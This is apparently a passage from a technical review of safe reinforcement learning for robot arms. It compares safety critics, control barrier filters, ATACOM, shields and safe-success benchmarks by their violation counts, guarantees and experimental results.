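Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible states and actions. The bound is sublinear, so it grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it allows 100 failures in the first 10,000 steps, it allows 200 in 40,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, compared with 10,000 in a million at a constant failure rate. The bound guarantees that failures become rarer, but the total can still be large.

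The bound holds only if the permitted probability of failure shrinks during training in proportion to 1/√t, so the limit at step 10,000 is a tenth of the limit at step 100. The bound also grows with the size of the problem. Dividing the range of each joint of a seven-joint arm into ten positions gives ten million states, which multiplies the bound by more than 3,000 even before counting actions or objects. The formula therefore doesn't give a usable number of failures for a robot that works from camera images.

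The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including two in which a Panda arm had to push an upright block to a goal without toppling it, or push a block without leaving a marked area. Across the tasks, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. Even with the permitted probability of failure set to zero, there were quite a few failures early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that avoiding every failure is impossible when the robot learns purely online and its only safety signal is the failure itself.

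### The egg task

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the critic to change the reward instead of blocking actions. Its method, SORL, reduces positive rewards in proportion to the estimated risk. If the risk is 0.3 and the weight on it is 1, a reward of 10 becomes 7. An actual failure brings a large fixed penalty, an idea taken from SMBPO.

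In one of the seven tasks used to test SORL, a simulated hand has to turn an egg to a target position, and the egg breaks if the hand presses with more than 20 newtons. This violation is a physical event close to the kind of damage that matters in manipulation, whereas Safety-Gymnasium sets range limits on finger joints. SORL broke the egg less often during training than six other methods, including SQRL and Recovery RL, and earned a similar return.

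However, the comparison puts some of the other methods at a disadvantage. Honari and colleagues switched off pre-training to treat all the methods alike, although SQRL and Recovery RL were designed around it. Thananjeyan and colleagues had found that Recovery RL did much worse without it. The egg comparison also used the model-free version of Recovery RL, which had struggled on the block tasks. The result therefore favours SORL for a robot that starts with no data on failures, but does not show which method is best for a robot that has some.

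### Do the counts matter if training happens in a simulator?

All of the manipulation results so far come from simulators. If a policy never learns on the physical robot, Wagner and colleagues are right to judge only the finished policy, because the number of violations it made in simulation is no reason to prefer a different policy.

Violation counts from very long simulated training runs are also a poor forecast of what would happen on hardware. Eckel and his co-authors trained for 10 million steps on their larger tasks, which would take a physical robot more than eleven days at 10 commands per second. Luo and colleagues needed 1 to 2.5 hours on a real arm, which at the same rate is at most 90,000 steps, or less than 1% as many. A cost rate averaged over such a long simulated run mostly describes a stage of learning that the physical robot would never reach.

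But many robots keep learning after they leave the simulator. A simulated glass may slide more easily than a real one, and a policy that has to adjust to the difference explores on the real table. SQRL's two phases fit this case, since failures count only in the second. The same applies to policies that start from human demonstrations and then improve through trial and error on the robot.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, studied this kind of fine-tuning on a physical Franka arm. They counted failures that a person has to put right, such as breaking an object or knocking it out of reach. The three tasks were pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, pushing past a moving obstacle, and a form of soccer with a boundary. Before each action, a learned model predicts the next few steps and adds up the probability of failure. If the sum is too high, a recovery policy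 acts instead. The method reduced these failures by 73.1% on average and improved task performance by 11.3%. This is the strongest evidence for including violation counts in comparisons, because each avoided failure saved someone a repair or reset.

A remaining weakness is that the critic can be wrong about situations it has rarely seen. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a critic that also estimates its own uncertainty. For each action, the network outputs a predicted risk and three numbers (α, β and ν) that describe the evidence behind it. The uncertainty is

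$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

where ν reflects how much evidence supports the prediction. With α = 3 and β = 2, the uncertainty is 1 when ν is 1 and falls to 0.1 when ν is 10. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, so an unfamiliar action doesn't pass just because the critic has no record of it going wrong. The network produces all four numbers in one pass, which keeps the check fast enough for real-time control.

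Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a real Franka arm learning to insert a USB connector. SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based safe reinforcement learning and the highest final task success among the methods compared. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task and conditions. They do not guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

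### Violations before the count begins

Recovery RL, *Failure-Aware RL* and SEVI all use examples of failure collected before online learning starts. For the block tasks, Thananjeyan and his co-authors guided the gripper towards the red block and added random movements near it, which made it likely to topple something. They gave Recovery RL 20,000 steps of such data, although 1,000 were enough for good results. The online count leaves out the violations in these data, so it understates how many violations the robot needed in order to learn. Recovery RL's comparison with earlier methods that used a safety critic is still fair, because they received the same data. SQRL's online count is also too low when pre-training takes place on hardware.

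Collecting failures in advance can still be worthwhile, because a person can supervise, slow the arm down and replace the glass with a plastic cup, and the same data can serve several tasks. Suppose one robot topples 40 objects to train its critic and then has 10 violations on each new task, while another robot without a critic has 35 per task. Counting only online violations, the robot with the critic does better from the first task. When the 40 earlier failures are included, it has 50 violations after one task, compared with 35 for the other robot. Its total is lower only from the second task, when it has 60 and the other robot has 70.

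## Requiring that limits are never broken

A safety critic learns from failures, whether they happen before or after the count begins, but many of a robot arm's limits are known before it moves. The manufacturer lists the range and top speed of each joint, and the distance between two objects can be calculated with geometry. *Robot reinforcement learning* (Robohub, 2021), written by the developers of a method called ATACOM, argues that a learning robot should use this knowledge from its first step, since engineers can usually write such limits as formulas and often know how the robot moves.

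The case for requiring that limits are never broken is strongest near people and costly equipment, where a low average rate of violations isn't enough. An arm that hits a person in one episode out of a thousand would, at 500 episodes a day, hit someone every two days on average. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods that guarantee safety in both training and operation, and considers such guarantees necessary wherever a failure would be disastrous.

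### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far the robot is from a limit. It is positive in the safe region, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In the box task, h can be the distance between the gripper and the glass. The robot may reduce h, but only at a rate that shrinks as h approaches zero:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

Here α is a constant that sets how fast the robot may approach. A safety filter takes the action that the policy proposes and finds the closest action that meets this condition. For an arm that accepts velocity commands u at position x, the filter solves

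$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \ \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot u + \alpha h(x) \ge 0$$

where ∇h is the direction in which the distance grows fastest.

Suppose the gripper is 0.10 m from the glass, α is 2 per second, and the policy outputs a command of 0.5 m/s straight towards the glass. Then dh/dt is −0.5, and −0.5 + 2 × 0.10 = −0.3, which is below zero. The highest speed that meets the condition is 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 m/s, so the filter reduces the command to 0.2 m/s. At 0.05 m from the glass, the highest speed is 0.1 m/s. A gripper that starts at 0.10 m and always moves at the highest permitted speed is 0.037 m from the glass after half a second and 0.014 m after a second, and it never reaches the glass. If the command also includes 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter doesn't change that part, because it doesn't bring the gripper closer.

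A larger α lets the robot work faster near the glass but leaves less margin for delays in digital control. With α at 40 per second and the gripper 2 cm away, the filter permits up to 0.8 m/s, so a request for 0.5 m/s passes unchanged. If the arm receives 20 commands per second, it travels 2.5 cm before the next command and hits the glass.

The example also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. Motors produce acceleration, which a filter cannot directly restrict using a limit on position alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) solves this by limiting a combination of position and speed. For the gripper, the new limit is the speed limit from the example (at most 2 × distance), and the arm has to brake early enough to respect it.

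*VLSA* (2025) presents *AEGIS*, which adds such a filter to a vision-language-action model. The filter changes an action only if the action is unsafe, and it is quick because it solves an optimisation problem with a single linear constraint. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a larger system in which a slow loop, running about once a second, uses language models to turn written safety rules into formal logic, while a filter of this kind runs in a fast loop that needs only geometry. In simulation, AEGIS raised the share of trials without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%, but the other 22.1% still had collisions. The barrier condition covers only the obstacles and distances that the system has modelled.

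### How ATACOM reshapes actions

A filter corrects the policy after it has proposed an unsafe action. ATACOM (short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") changes what the policy's actions mean, so that every action it can choose is safe. Liu and colleagues build the method in four steps:

1. Write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state. For the glass, k is minus the distance, so at 0.10 m it is −0.10.
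2. Add a slack variable μ, which can't be negative, and require k(s) + μ = 0. The slack is the room left before the limit, here 0.10 m.
3. Collect all pairs of state and slack that satisfy the equation. They form a surface called the constraint manifold, and every point on it corresponds to a safe state.
4. At the current point, find the directions that run along the surface, which together make up its tangent space. The policy chooses how fast to move in these directions.

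The Robohub article compares this to a point on a sphere. If the point's velocity is always tangent to the sphere, the point stays on the surface.

The slack follows a rule of its own, dμ/dt = a(μ)u_μ, where u_μ is a control input for the slack and the function a(μ) is zero when μ is zero. The slack therefore shrinks ever more slowly and never runs out. For a single limit and an arm that accepts velocity commands, an action u towards the limit produces the velocity

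$$v = \frac{a(\mu)}{\sqrt{1 + a(\mu)^2}}\; u$$

With a(μ) = 20μ, an action of 0.5 m/s moves the gripper at 0.45 m/s when it is 10 cm from the glass, 0.10 m/s at 1 cm and 0.01 m/s at 1 mm. The policy can command full speed at any time without the gripper reaching the glass.

The full controller adds two corrections:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger} c \;+\; B_u u$$

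The first term cancels the drift ψ, which is how the limit values change without any action, for example because an obstacle is approaching. The middle term pulls the robot back to the manifold if small errors have pushed it off, where c = k + μ is the distance from the manifold and λ sets the rate of correction. The last term is the policy's action u along the tangent directions B_u. J_u describes how the control inputs change c, and † marks its pseudoinverse, which converts a desired change in c into control inputs.

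Liu and colleagues prove that a robot under this controller stays on the manifold if the model of its motion is correct, the limits are differentiable and the motors can carry out the commands. The proof also requires that the robot never reach more limits at once than it has control inputs, so an arm with seven joints must not be at more than seven.

They also compared ATACOM with a control barrier filter on a simulated drone with random disturbances. ATACOM was safer. They attribute this to ATACOM adjusting actions gradually as the drone approaches a limit, whereas the filter changes them only once the barrier condition fails. ATACOM also needed less computation, but this saved only about 7 minutes in 5 hours of training.

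### ATACOM on physical robots

The main manipulation test was air hockey, in which a seven-joint KUKA arm strikes a puck towards the opponent's goal. The arm had to stay within 21 limits: 14 on joint positions, two on the height of the hand, three that keep the hand away from the table's edges, and two on the height of the elbow and shoulder. In simulation, with a correct model of the arm's top speed, the arm broke at least one limit in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 commands per second and to errors in following the commands.

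The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but in only 12% on the physical table, where the arm and puck moved differently. Liu and colleagues then trained it further on the real arm for 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. After 500 episodes the policy was worse than at the start, but by the end it scored in 71% of attempts. A conventional motion planner scored in 30%, although it hit the puck harder (1.23 m/s against 0.97 m/s). The largest violation in the regular test rounds stayed close to zero.

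This is good evidence for hard limits, because the policy kept changing on real hardware and improved a great deal. But it is weak evidence about pressing or pushing. All 21 limits concern position, and Zhang and colleagues don't count hitting as a contact-rich task because the contact is only momentary.

An earlier study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), extended ATACOM to mobile robots and more complex obstacles, using the two-armed TIAGo++. Because the obstacles' shapes were hard to write as formulas, the limits used learned signed distance functions, networks that estimate a point's distance from a surface. With these limits, the robot could reach into a shelf and hold a cup upright while avoiding a person in a shared workspace. However, according to Liu and colleagues, ATACOM studies before the air hockey experiment ran only pre-trained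 policies on real robots, so the TIAGo++ results are evidence of safe operation on hardware but not of safe learning there.

### Limits that apply in one direction

The original ATACOM also slows a robot that is moving away from a limit. In the example above, a gripper 1 cm from the glass that tries to retreat at 0.5 m/s moves at only 0.10 m/s, so it spends more time close to the glass than it needs to and explores less of the table.

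*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its version, ATACOM-DC, first cancels the drift and then checks whether the policy's action would bring the robot closer to each limit. It ignores the limits that the robot would move away from and reshapes the action using only the rest. The gripper can now retreat at close to 0.5 m/s but still approaches as slowly as before. With a perfect model, ATACOM-DC gives the same guarantee as the original.

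Magliano and colleagues tested both versions in simulation on the KUKA air hockey task, a simpler air hockey task with a three-joint arm, and a drone that follows a moving target, with 15 seeds each. ATACOM-DC learned faster on all three and generally performed better at the end. They measured violations by how far the robot went beyond its limits, added up over an episode. This total was close to zero for both versions, and lower or about the same for ATACOM-DC except early in training. On the KUKA task, faster strokes may have caused small violations, because the model leaves out motor torque and the low-level controller. The results suggest that some of the slower learning and weaker performance under hard limits came from the way ATACOM enforced them, rather than from the limits themselves. This difference between the versions has not yet been shown on a physical arm.

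### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

Krasowski and colleagues classify provably safe methods by how they handle unsafe actions. Suppose a gripper can approach the glass at speeds from 0 to 0.5 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, only speeds up to 0.2 m/s are safe, and the policy prefers 0.5 m/s.

- **Replacement** swaps the unsafe action for a different safe one. This can be a random choice among 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, or the action of a failsafe controller, such as a stop.
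- **Projection** picks the closest safe action, 0.2 m/s. The control barrier filter belongs here.
- **Masking** removes the three unsafe speeds before the policy chooses.

All three depend on a safety function that checks actions against a model. The function approves an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one approved action of its own. The second condition is needed because a gripper can be clear of the glass but moving too fast to stop. Under this rule, a robot that starts in a safe state with an approved action can always continue safely. The function must never approve an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

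Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They combined each method with five learning algorithms and ten seeds, and trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. All methods used the same set of verified safe states, so differences in the results come only from how each method handled unsafe actions.

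The table shows tests of finished drone policies for two of the algorithms, PPO and TD3. A reward closer to zero is better. The intervention rate is the share of steps in which the safety function altered the action. Masking has no comparable rate because it never alters an action the policy has chosen.

| Method | TD3: reward | TD3: intervention rate | PPO: reward | PPO: intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
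| No safety method | −0.90 | – | −0.86 | – |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.19 | 12% | −0.39 | 23% |
| Replacement, failsafe controller | −0.26 | 5% | −0.27 | 27% |
| Projection | −0.25 | 26% | −0.31 | 47% |
| Masking | −0.16 | – | −0.43 | – |

No provably safe method had a violation, while the violation rate without a safety method was 0.95 for TD3 and 0.94 for PPO. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than projection or masking, but the order depends on the algorithm. Masking did best with TD3 and worst of the safe methods with PPO, where several of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.1.

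Projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors can also leave the optimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend replacement unless a suitable barrier function is already available.

Penalizing each intervention often helped the policy learn to stay away from the limits. For discrete-action PPO with projection, the penalty cut the intervention rate from 46% to 2% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. For TD3 with random replacement, the penalty made no clear difference.

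These results may not carry over to robot arms. The drone has six state variables and two control inputs, whereas a seven-joint arm has 14 state variables before counting any objects, and part of the calculation behind the benchmark requires too much computation for larger systems. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of provably safe reinforcement learning, but only three dealt with robot manipulation. No general method existed for masking with continuous actions, and the version they tested works only if the safe actions form a box with the same centre as the full range.

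### Shields near people

When the arm is close to a person, a safety function also has to allow for where the person might move. One way is to approve a movement only if the arm could stop before the person could reach it. If a hand can move at 2 m/s and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the person must be at least 0.4 m away, plus the distance the arm covers while braking. If the person is closer, the shield stops the arm. That makes a handover impossible, so a shield for shared work may instead slow the arm to a speed at which contact would be harmless.

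Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) describe *Human-Robot Gym*, their simulated benchmark for human-robot collaboration, as the first benchmark suite to include a shield that provably guarantees human safety. Because the shield guarantees safety, learning methods can be compared on task performance alone. On six tasks, they found that current methods still struggled, that a policy rewarded for imitating an expert's actions could outperform the expert, and that the policies hardly overfitted to their training data. These findings show that useful learning is possible behind a shield, but not how much time the arm loses to stopping and slowing, which would matter in a factory.

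### What to report besides zero violations

A violation count of zero can come from a guarantee, from luck or from too little testing. A policy that violates a limit in 9% of episodes still has about a 6% chance of completing 30 test episodes without a violation. In the drone benchmark, the fixed-list version of PPO had no violations in its final tests, even without a safety method. A study that claims a guarantee should therefore report both what the guarantee depends on and how the method behaved.

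Evaluations should first report what the method assumes about the robot and its sensors. Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM with a simple hand-written policy that steered a simulated robot through moving obstacles, running 1,000 episodes per setting. In one comparison, ten obstacles moved in a fixed pattern at up to the robot's own top speed, and only the information ATACOM had about them changed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of episodes when ATACOM was given each obstacle's exact speed, 64% when it estimated the speeds from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary at each step.

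Even with exact speeds, the robot failed in 10% of episodes. Liu and colleagues explain that several obstacles sometimes closed in at once and left no action that would avoid a collision. The Robohub article gives the example of prey that can dodge each predator and still be trapped when they surround it. Studies should report how often no safe action existed and what the robot did then. In some projection methods, the robot falls back on the previous step's plan, which ends in a safe state.

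How often a method changes the policy's actions also matters. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone tests with SAC, projection altered 52% of actions and random replacement altered 5%, although neither led to any violations. A policy that needs correction at about half of its steps has not learned to avoid the limits, so it is likely to be dangerous if the filter fails or someone switches it off. Random replacement also earned a higher reward, −0.15 against −0.20.

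Finally, the method must finish its calculation before the next command is due. At 50 commands per second, it has 20 milliseconds. If it takes 30, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s has travelled 1.5 cm since the measurement used in the calculation. The longest calculation time therefore matters more than the average. Some exact methods are too slow for most arms. Krasowski and colleagues note that one of them, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes infeasible above four state variables.

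### When the model is wrong

The main objection to hard guarantees is that they hold only if the model matches the real robot and its surroundings closely enough. If a camera places the glass 3 cm further away than it is, the barrier filter from the example will let the gripper hit it. ATACOM has the same weakness. In the air hockey simulation, Liu and colleagues gave it a model in which the arm's top speed was 10% to 50% too high. The arm could not carry out some of the commands, and violations increased. When the model's top speed was too low, there were generally fewer violations, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less.

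One reply is to allow for the error. A 3 cm margin around the glass protects it from the camera's mistake, but the gripper can then no longer pick up anything within 3 cm of where the glass appears to be. For ATACOM, Liu and colleagues prove that a bounded model error leads to a bounded violation:

$$\text{largest lasting violation} \le \frac{\eta_J\,\omega}{\lambda}$$

Here ω is the largest error in the modelled motion, η_J is how strongly the limit responds to motion, and λ is the strength of the pull back to the manifold. With an error of at most 0.02 m/s, η_J = 1 and λ = 10 per second, the gripper goes at most 2 mm past the limit, so a 2 mm margin is enough to compensate. The engineer still has to know the largest error. Krasowski and colleagues suggest checking the model against recordings of the real system, and they warn that a model that allows for too much error leaves the robot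 only trivial safe actions, such as standing still.

An extra 2 mm of travel can break a limit on contact force. If an arm presses against a surface with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, that distance adds 40 newtons, twice the limit in the box task. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins, ends or changes from sticking to sliding. They suggest using separate certificates for the different kinds of contact, combined with compliant control, which makes the arm give way like a spring. With an arm stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the same 2 mm adds only about 2 newtons.

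Another reply is to learn the limits from data. This works well for the shape of a shelf, because a network can learn distances from the geometry before the arm moves. It is harder when the robot has to discover the limit through experience. Distributional ATACOM, an extension that Magliano and colleagues also tested, learns how much violation to expect and how uncertain that estimate is, and becomes more cautious as uncertainty grows. In one of their simulated air hockey tasks, the safest and fastest-learning version learned the limits directly and skipped the usual unconstrained warm-up phase. But it still violated the limits while learning them, so during that time it gave no stronger guarantee than a safety critic.

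A robot arm can enforce joint range, speed and distance to people as hard limits from the first step, and use a learned critic for limits that nobody can write down in advance, such as how hard the arm may squeeze an unfamiliar object.

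## Judging by tasks completed without harm

Someone who asks a robot to clear a table wants it to do so without breaking any glasses. The safe success rate measures this because it scores success and safety on the same trial.

The share of tasks completed without harm can't be calculated from separate averages for success and safety. If a policy completes the task in 70% of trials and violates a limit in 30%, the violations may all fall in the failed trials, which makes the safe success rate 70%, or all in the successful ones, which makes it 40%. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) report that their fine-tuning method cut cumulative cost by 57% on average and raised task success by 0.13 over SafeVLA, but these figures don't show how many more tasks the robot completes without harm. *SafeDojo* (2026) measures this directly. It trains a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning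 inside a learned video model of the scene, and counts a success only if the robot hit nothing. On the simulated SafeLIBERO benchmark, its safe success rate was 8.25 points above that of the strongest competing method.

### Measuring damage

A safe success rate needs a way to detect harm. OopsieVerse uses its health scores. To work out mechanical damage to each part of an object, the software splits the contact forces into a component along the part's acceleration, F∥, and a component at right angles to it, F⊥. A knock that sends a glass moving adds mostly to F∥. A squeeze from both sides barely accelerates the glass and adds mostly to F⊥. The health lost in one time step is

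$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\ 0\big)$$

Here α and β are the weights on knocks and squeezes, E is the damage threshold, and Λ is the health lost per step for each unit of load above E.

For a wineglass, Balaji and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.5, the threshold to 15 and the scale to 100. The high scale makes the glass brittle. With forces in newtons, a knock of 16 newtons is one unit over the threshold and removes all 100 points of health in a single step. A squeeze counts half as much, so the glass is unharmed at 30 newtons and broken at 32. The robot has a threshold of 70 and a scale of only 0.2, so it wears out gradually. If it pushes steadily with 80 newtons, it loses 2 points per step and reaches zero after 50 steps.

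Heat and liquid damage follow the same pattern. A laptop, for example, loses 5 health points per step for each liquid particle touching it beyond the first 20. The software adds up the three kinds of damage, and an object with several parts has the health of its least healthy part. Only one of the two simulators that OopsieVerse supports models heat and liquid.

Someone has to estimate the parameters and enter them by hand. A beer bottle has the same threshold as the wineglass, while a wine bottle has a threshold of 50. Balaji and colleagues describe the formulas as approximations, so a safe success rate in OopsieVerse partly depends on how fragile the designers made each object.

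### Checking rules at each step

A damage formula can't detect the risk when an arm carries an open jar of beans, because nothing is harmed until the beans spill. ManiGuard handles such cases with rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold, or must hold until something else happens. One rule, an invariant, requires the target object and the obstacles around it to be upright and off the floor at every step. Another requires the jar to stay on the table until it is closed.

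Before each episode, the software turns every rule into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states. For the jar's ordering rule, the automaton starts in a waiting state. At each simulation step, it checks whether the jar is on the table and whether its lid is shut. If the lid shuts before the jar leaves the table, the automaton moves to a state in which the rule is met for the rest of the episode. If the jar leaves the table while open, the automaton moves to a violated state and stays there. The episode continues either way, so an arm that lifts the open jar can still finish the task and record an unsafe success. The rule doesn't require the robot to close the jar, so an arm that does nothing obeys it.

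In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, all designed by other researchers without safety in mind. Their ten rule templates cover eight kinds of hazard. One forbids the robot to touch clean items after raw food until it has sanitised the gripper.

The two benchmarks count violations differently. ManiGuard gives the same verdict whether an object topples once or five times, because the automaton never leaves the violated state. SafeManip resets the automaton once the robot has recovered, so it can count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts. It then divides the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied, so a robot isn't penalized for having more chances to fail. An arm that loses its hold in 3 of 20 grasps scores 0.15, as does one that loses its hold in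 6 of 40.

A reviewer checked all 81 violations the monitor flagged in human demonstrations, plus 19 cases where it found none, and agreed with it every time. This is good evidence that SafeManip raises few false alarms, but 19 cases are too few to show how many violations it misses.

### How inaction looks safe

Scoring success and safety together gives four possible outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Safe failures include the trials in which the robot never touched anything, which is why Peng and colleagues record engagement. They count a violation only from the arm's first contact with a task object, so

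$$\text{violation rate} = \text{engagement rate} \times \text{violation rate once engaged}$$

The table compares π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, before and after Peng and colleagues fine-tuned it by imitation on demonstrations that completed the task without a violation. They trained a separate version for each of six task families and ran each of 200 tasks three times.

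| Outcome of 600 simulated trials | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 2 | 179 |
| Unsafe success | 9 | 12 |
| Safe failure, touched an object | 112 | 218 |
| Safe failure, touched nothing | 352 | 98 |
| Unsafe failure | 125 | 93 |
| Engagement rate | 41.3% | 83.7% |
| Violation rate once engaged | 54.0% | 20.9% |
| Violation rate | 22.3% | 17.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model avoided violations in 78% of its trials, but it completed almost no tasks. In three quarters of those violation-free trials, it touched nothing. When it did touch something, it broke a rule more often than not. Fine-tuning doubled how often the model touched something and cut the risk of a violation when it did by more than half. The overall violation rate fell by only five percentage points because the increase in contact offset much of the reduction in risk.

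For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the overall rate even rose, from 16.7% to 23.8%, because engagement went from 56% to 96% while the rate once engaged fell only from 29.6% to 24.8%. The overall rate is the number of accidents to expect per hundred commands. The rate once engaged better measures how carefully the arm handles what it touches.

Engagement is a crude measure, since an arm that brushes a jar and then freezes counts as engaged. Huang and colleagues use a finer one, the share of a task's rules that come into play during a trial. They also show how a robot can lower its violation rate by giving up on the task. In an exploratory test, they added a long list of safety instructions to the prompt of a version of GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. The share of trials with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but task success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%.

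### Results for policies trained by imitation

Most of the evidence for scoring success and safety together comes from policies trained to imitate demonstrations. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T without further training on their tasks. They counted a completion as safe only if nothing was damaged.

| Simulated task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
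| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

With about 30 trials per task, 4% means the robot opened the microwave safely once. The exact figure is uncertain, but the gap between 92% and 4% is far too wide to be chance. The strict definition doesn't explain the gap either, because a few scratches would not bring average health down to 34. When the task was moving an item to the microwave, every completed trial was safe, so all the damage came from failed trials. If the successful fifth of trials kept full health, the others averaged about 12 points of health.

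In ManiGuard, 6% to 21% of a fine-tuned model's successes were unsafe, depending on the model. These figures understate the problem on most of the tasks because at least two thirds of each model's successes came from the Clutter family, in which the arm has to pick an object out of crowded tableware. No model broke a rule there in 5,775 simulated trials, although operators did record violations in a similar scene on a physical arm. The last column excludes Clutter.

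| Fine-tuned model | Task success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share without Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 31.8% | 29.8% | 6% | 20% (12 of 59) |
| π0 | 32.0% | 27.0% | 16% | 52% (30 of 58) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 19.7% | 15.5% | 21% | 76% (25 of 33) |
| SmolVLA | 9.5% | 7.5% | 21% | 92% (12 of 13) |

π0.5 and π0 complete almost the same share of tasks, so a ranking by success alone would call them equal. Outside Clutter, about half of π0's successes broke a rule, compared with a fifth of π0.5's.

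More demonstrations helped only where the model could already do the task. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations per task from 8 to 40, π0.5's safe success rate on Clutter rose from 64% to 80%. On the Cabinet family, where the arm has to put an object into a drawer without toppling anything, the rate never exceeded 4%.

SafeManip supports the same conclusion. The five policies that Huang and colleagues compared on RoboCasa365 broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of trials. The rate rose from 12% on the shortest tasks to 60% on the longest. On LIBERO, the policies that succeeded more often were also safer. On RoboCasa365, they tended to be less safe, but with five policies this could easily be chance. In a more informative test of a single model, different training data raised GR00T's task success from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per occasion stayed at about 0.05.

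Selecting demonstrations for safety seems to help. In one of Balaji and colleagues' imitation tests, a policy trained on all demonstrations wiped the countertop in every trial but did so safely in only 35%. When they removed demonstrations in which any object's health had fallen below 95, safe completion rose substantially across five tasks, and the resulting policies were also safer on a physical arm.

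### Reinforcement learning with a damage penalty

None of these imitation results compares safe reinforcement learning methods. Balaji and colleagues also ran three simulated tests with reinforcement learning, all using PPO with a fixed-weight penalty for damage. They counted a trial as safe if the robot finished the task and every object stayed above 95 points of health.

| Task | What reinforcement learning trained | Training steps | Safe completion without the damage signal | Safe completion with it |
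|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cereal box among bottles | A small network that steers a frozen imitation policy | 520,000 | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | An imitation policy, fine-tuned | 30,000 | 20% | 100% |
| Place a plate | A new policy, from scratch | 100,000 | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The cereal box policy turns random noise into a movement. Reinforcement learning did not change the policy and only learned which noise to feed it, so it could select movements the policy could already produce but not add new ones. This may explain why the cereal box policy gained least. The water policy had learned from 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe, and already finished the task every time, so it only had to find a safer way to do it.

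Of the three tests, the plate test shows the penalty's effect most clearly, because Balaji and colleagues trained the same kind of policy with and without it. The task reward rose as the plate came closer to its target. The policy trained without the penalty learned to drop the plate, which is the quickest way to get it there, while the one trained with the penalty learned to set it down gently. In the water test, the 20% figure is for the imitation policy before any reinforcement learning, so the gain combines the effects of the penalty and further practice.

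The tests show that a policy can learn from a general damage signal, without a hand-written cost for each task. Every test used a fixed penalty, so the results don't show which safe reinforcement learning method is best. The same signal could serve as the cost in a constrained problem, which Balaji and colleagues formulate with a budget for total health lost. Comparing the Lagrangian method, a safety critic and a fixed penalty by their safe success on these tasks would be fairer than comparing them on limits on finger joints.

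### What a safe success rate leaves out

A safe success rate measures only the finished policy. Readers can't tell from the plate policy's 80% how many plates the arm dropped in 100,000 steps of practice, or whether another method would have needed half as many steps. The damage signal could provide some of this information, because the health lost can also be added up over training. Balaji and colleagues plot damage during training, which falls in all three tests with the penalty, but they leave it out of their headline figures.

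The rate also gives harmless and destructive failures the same score, zero. On ManiGuard's Cabinet tasks, the fine-tuned versions of π0.5 and SmolVLA both had a safe success rate of 0%, although π0.5 violated a rule in 30% of trials and SmolVLA in 59%. The rate can hide real improvements too. When Peng and colleagues trained and tested π0.5 with the safety rules written into the instructions for the Jar tasks, trials with a violation fell from 30 to 20 out of 78, but safe successes also fell, from 21 to 19, so the model scored slightly worse.

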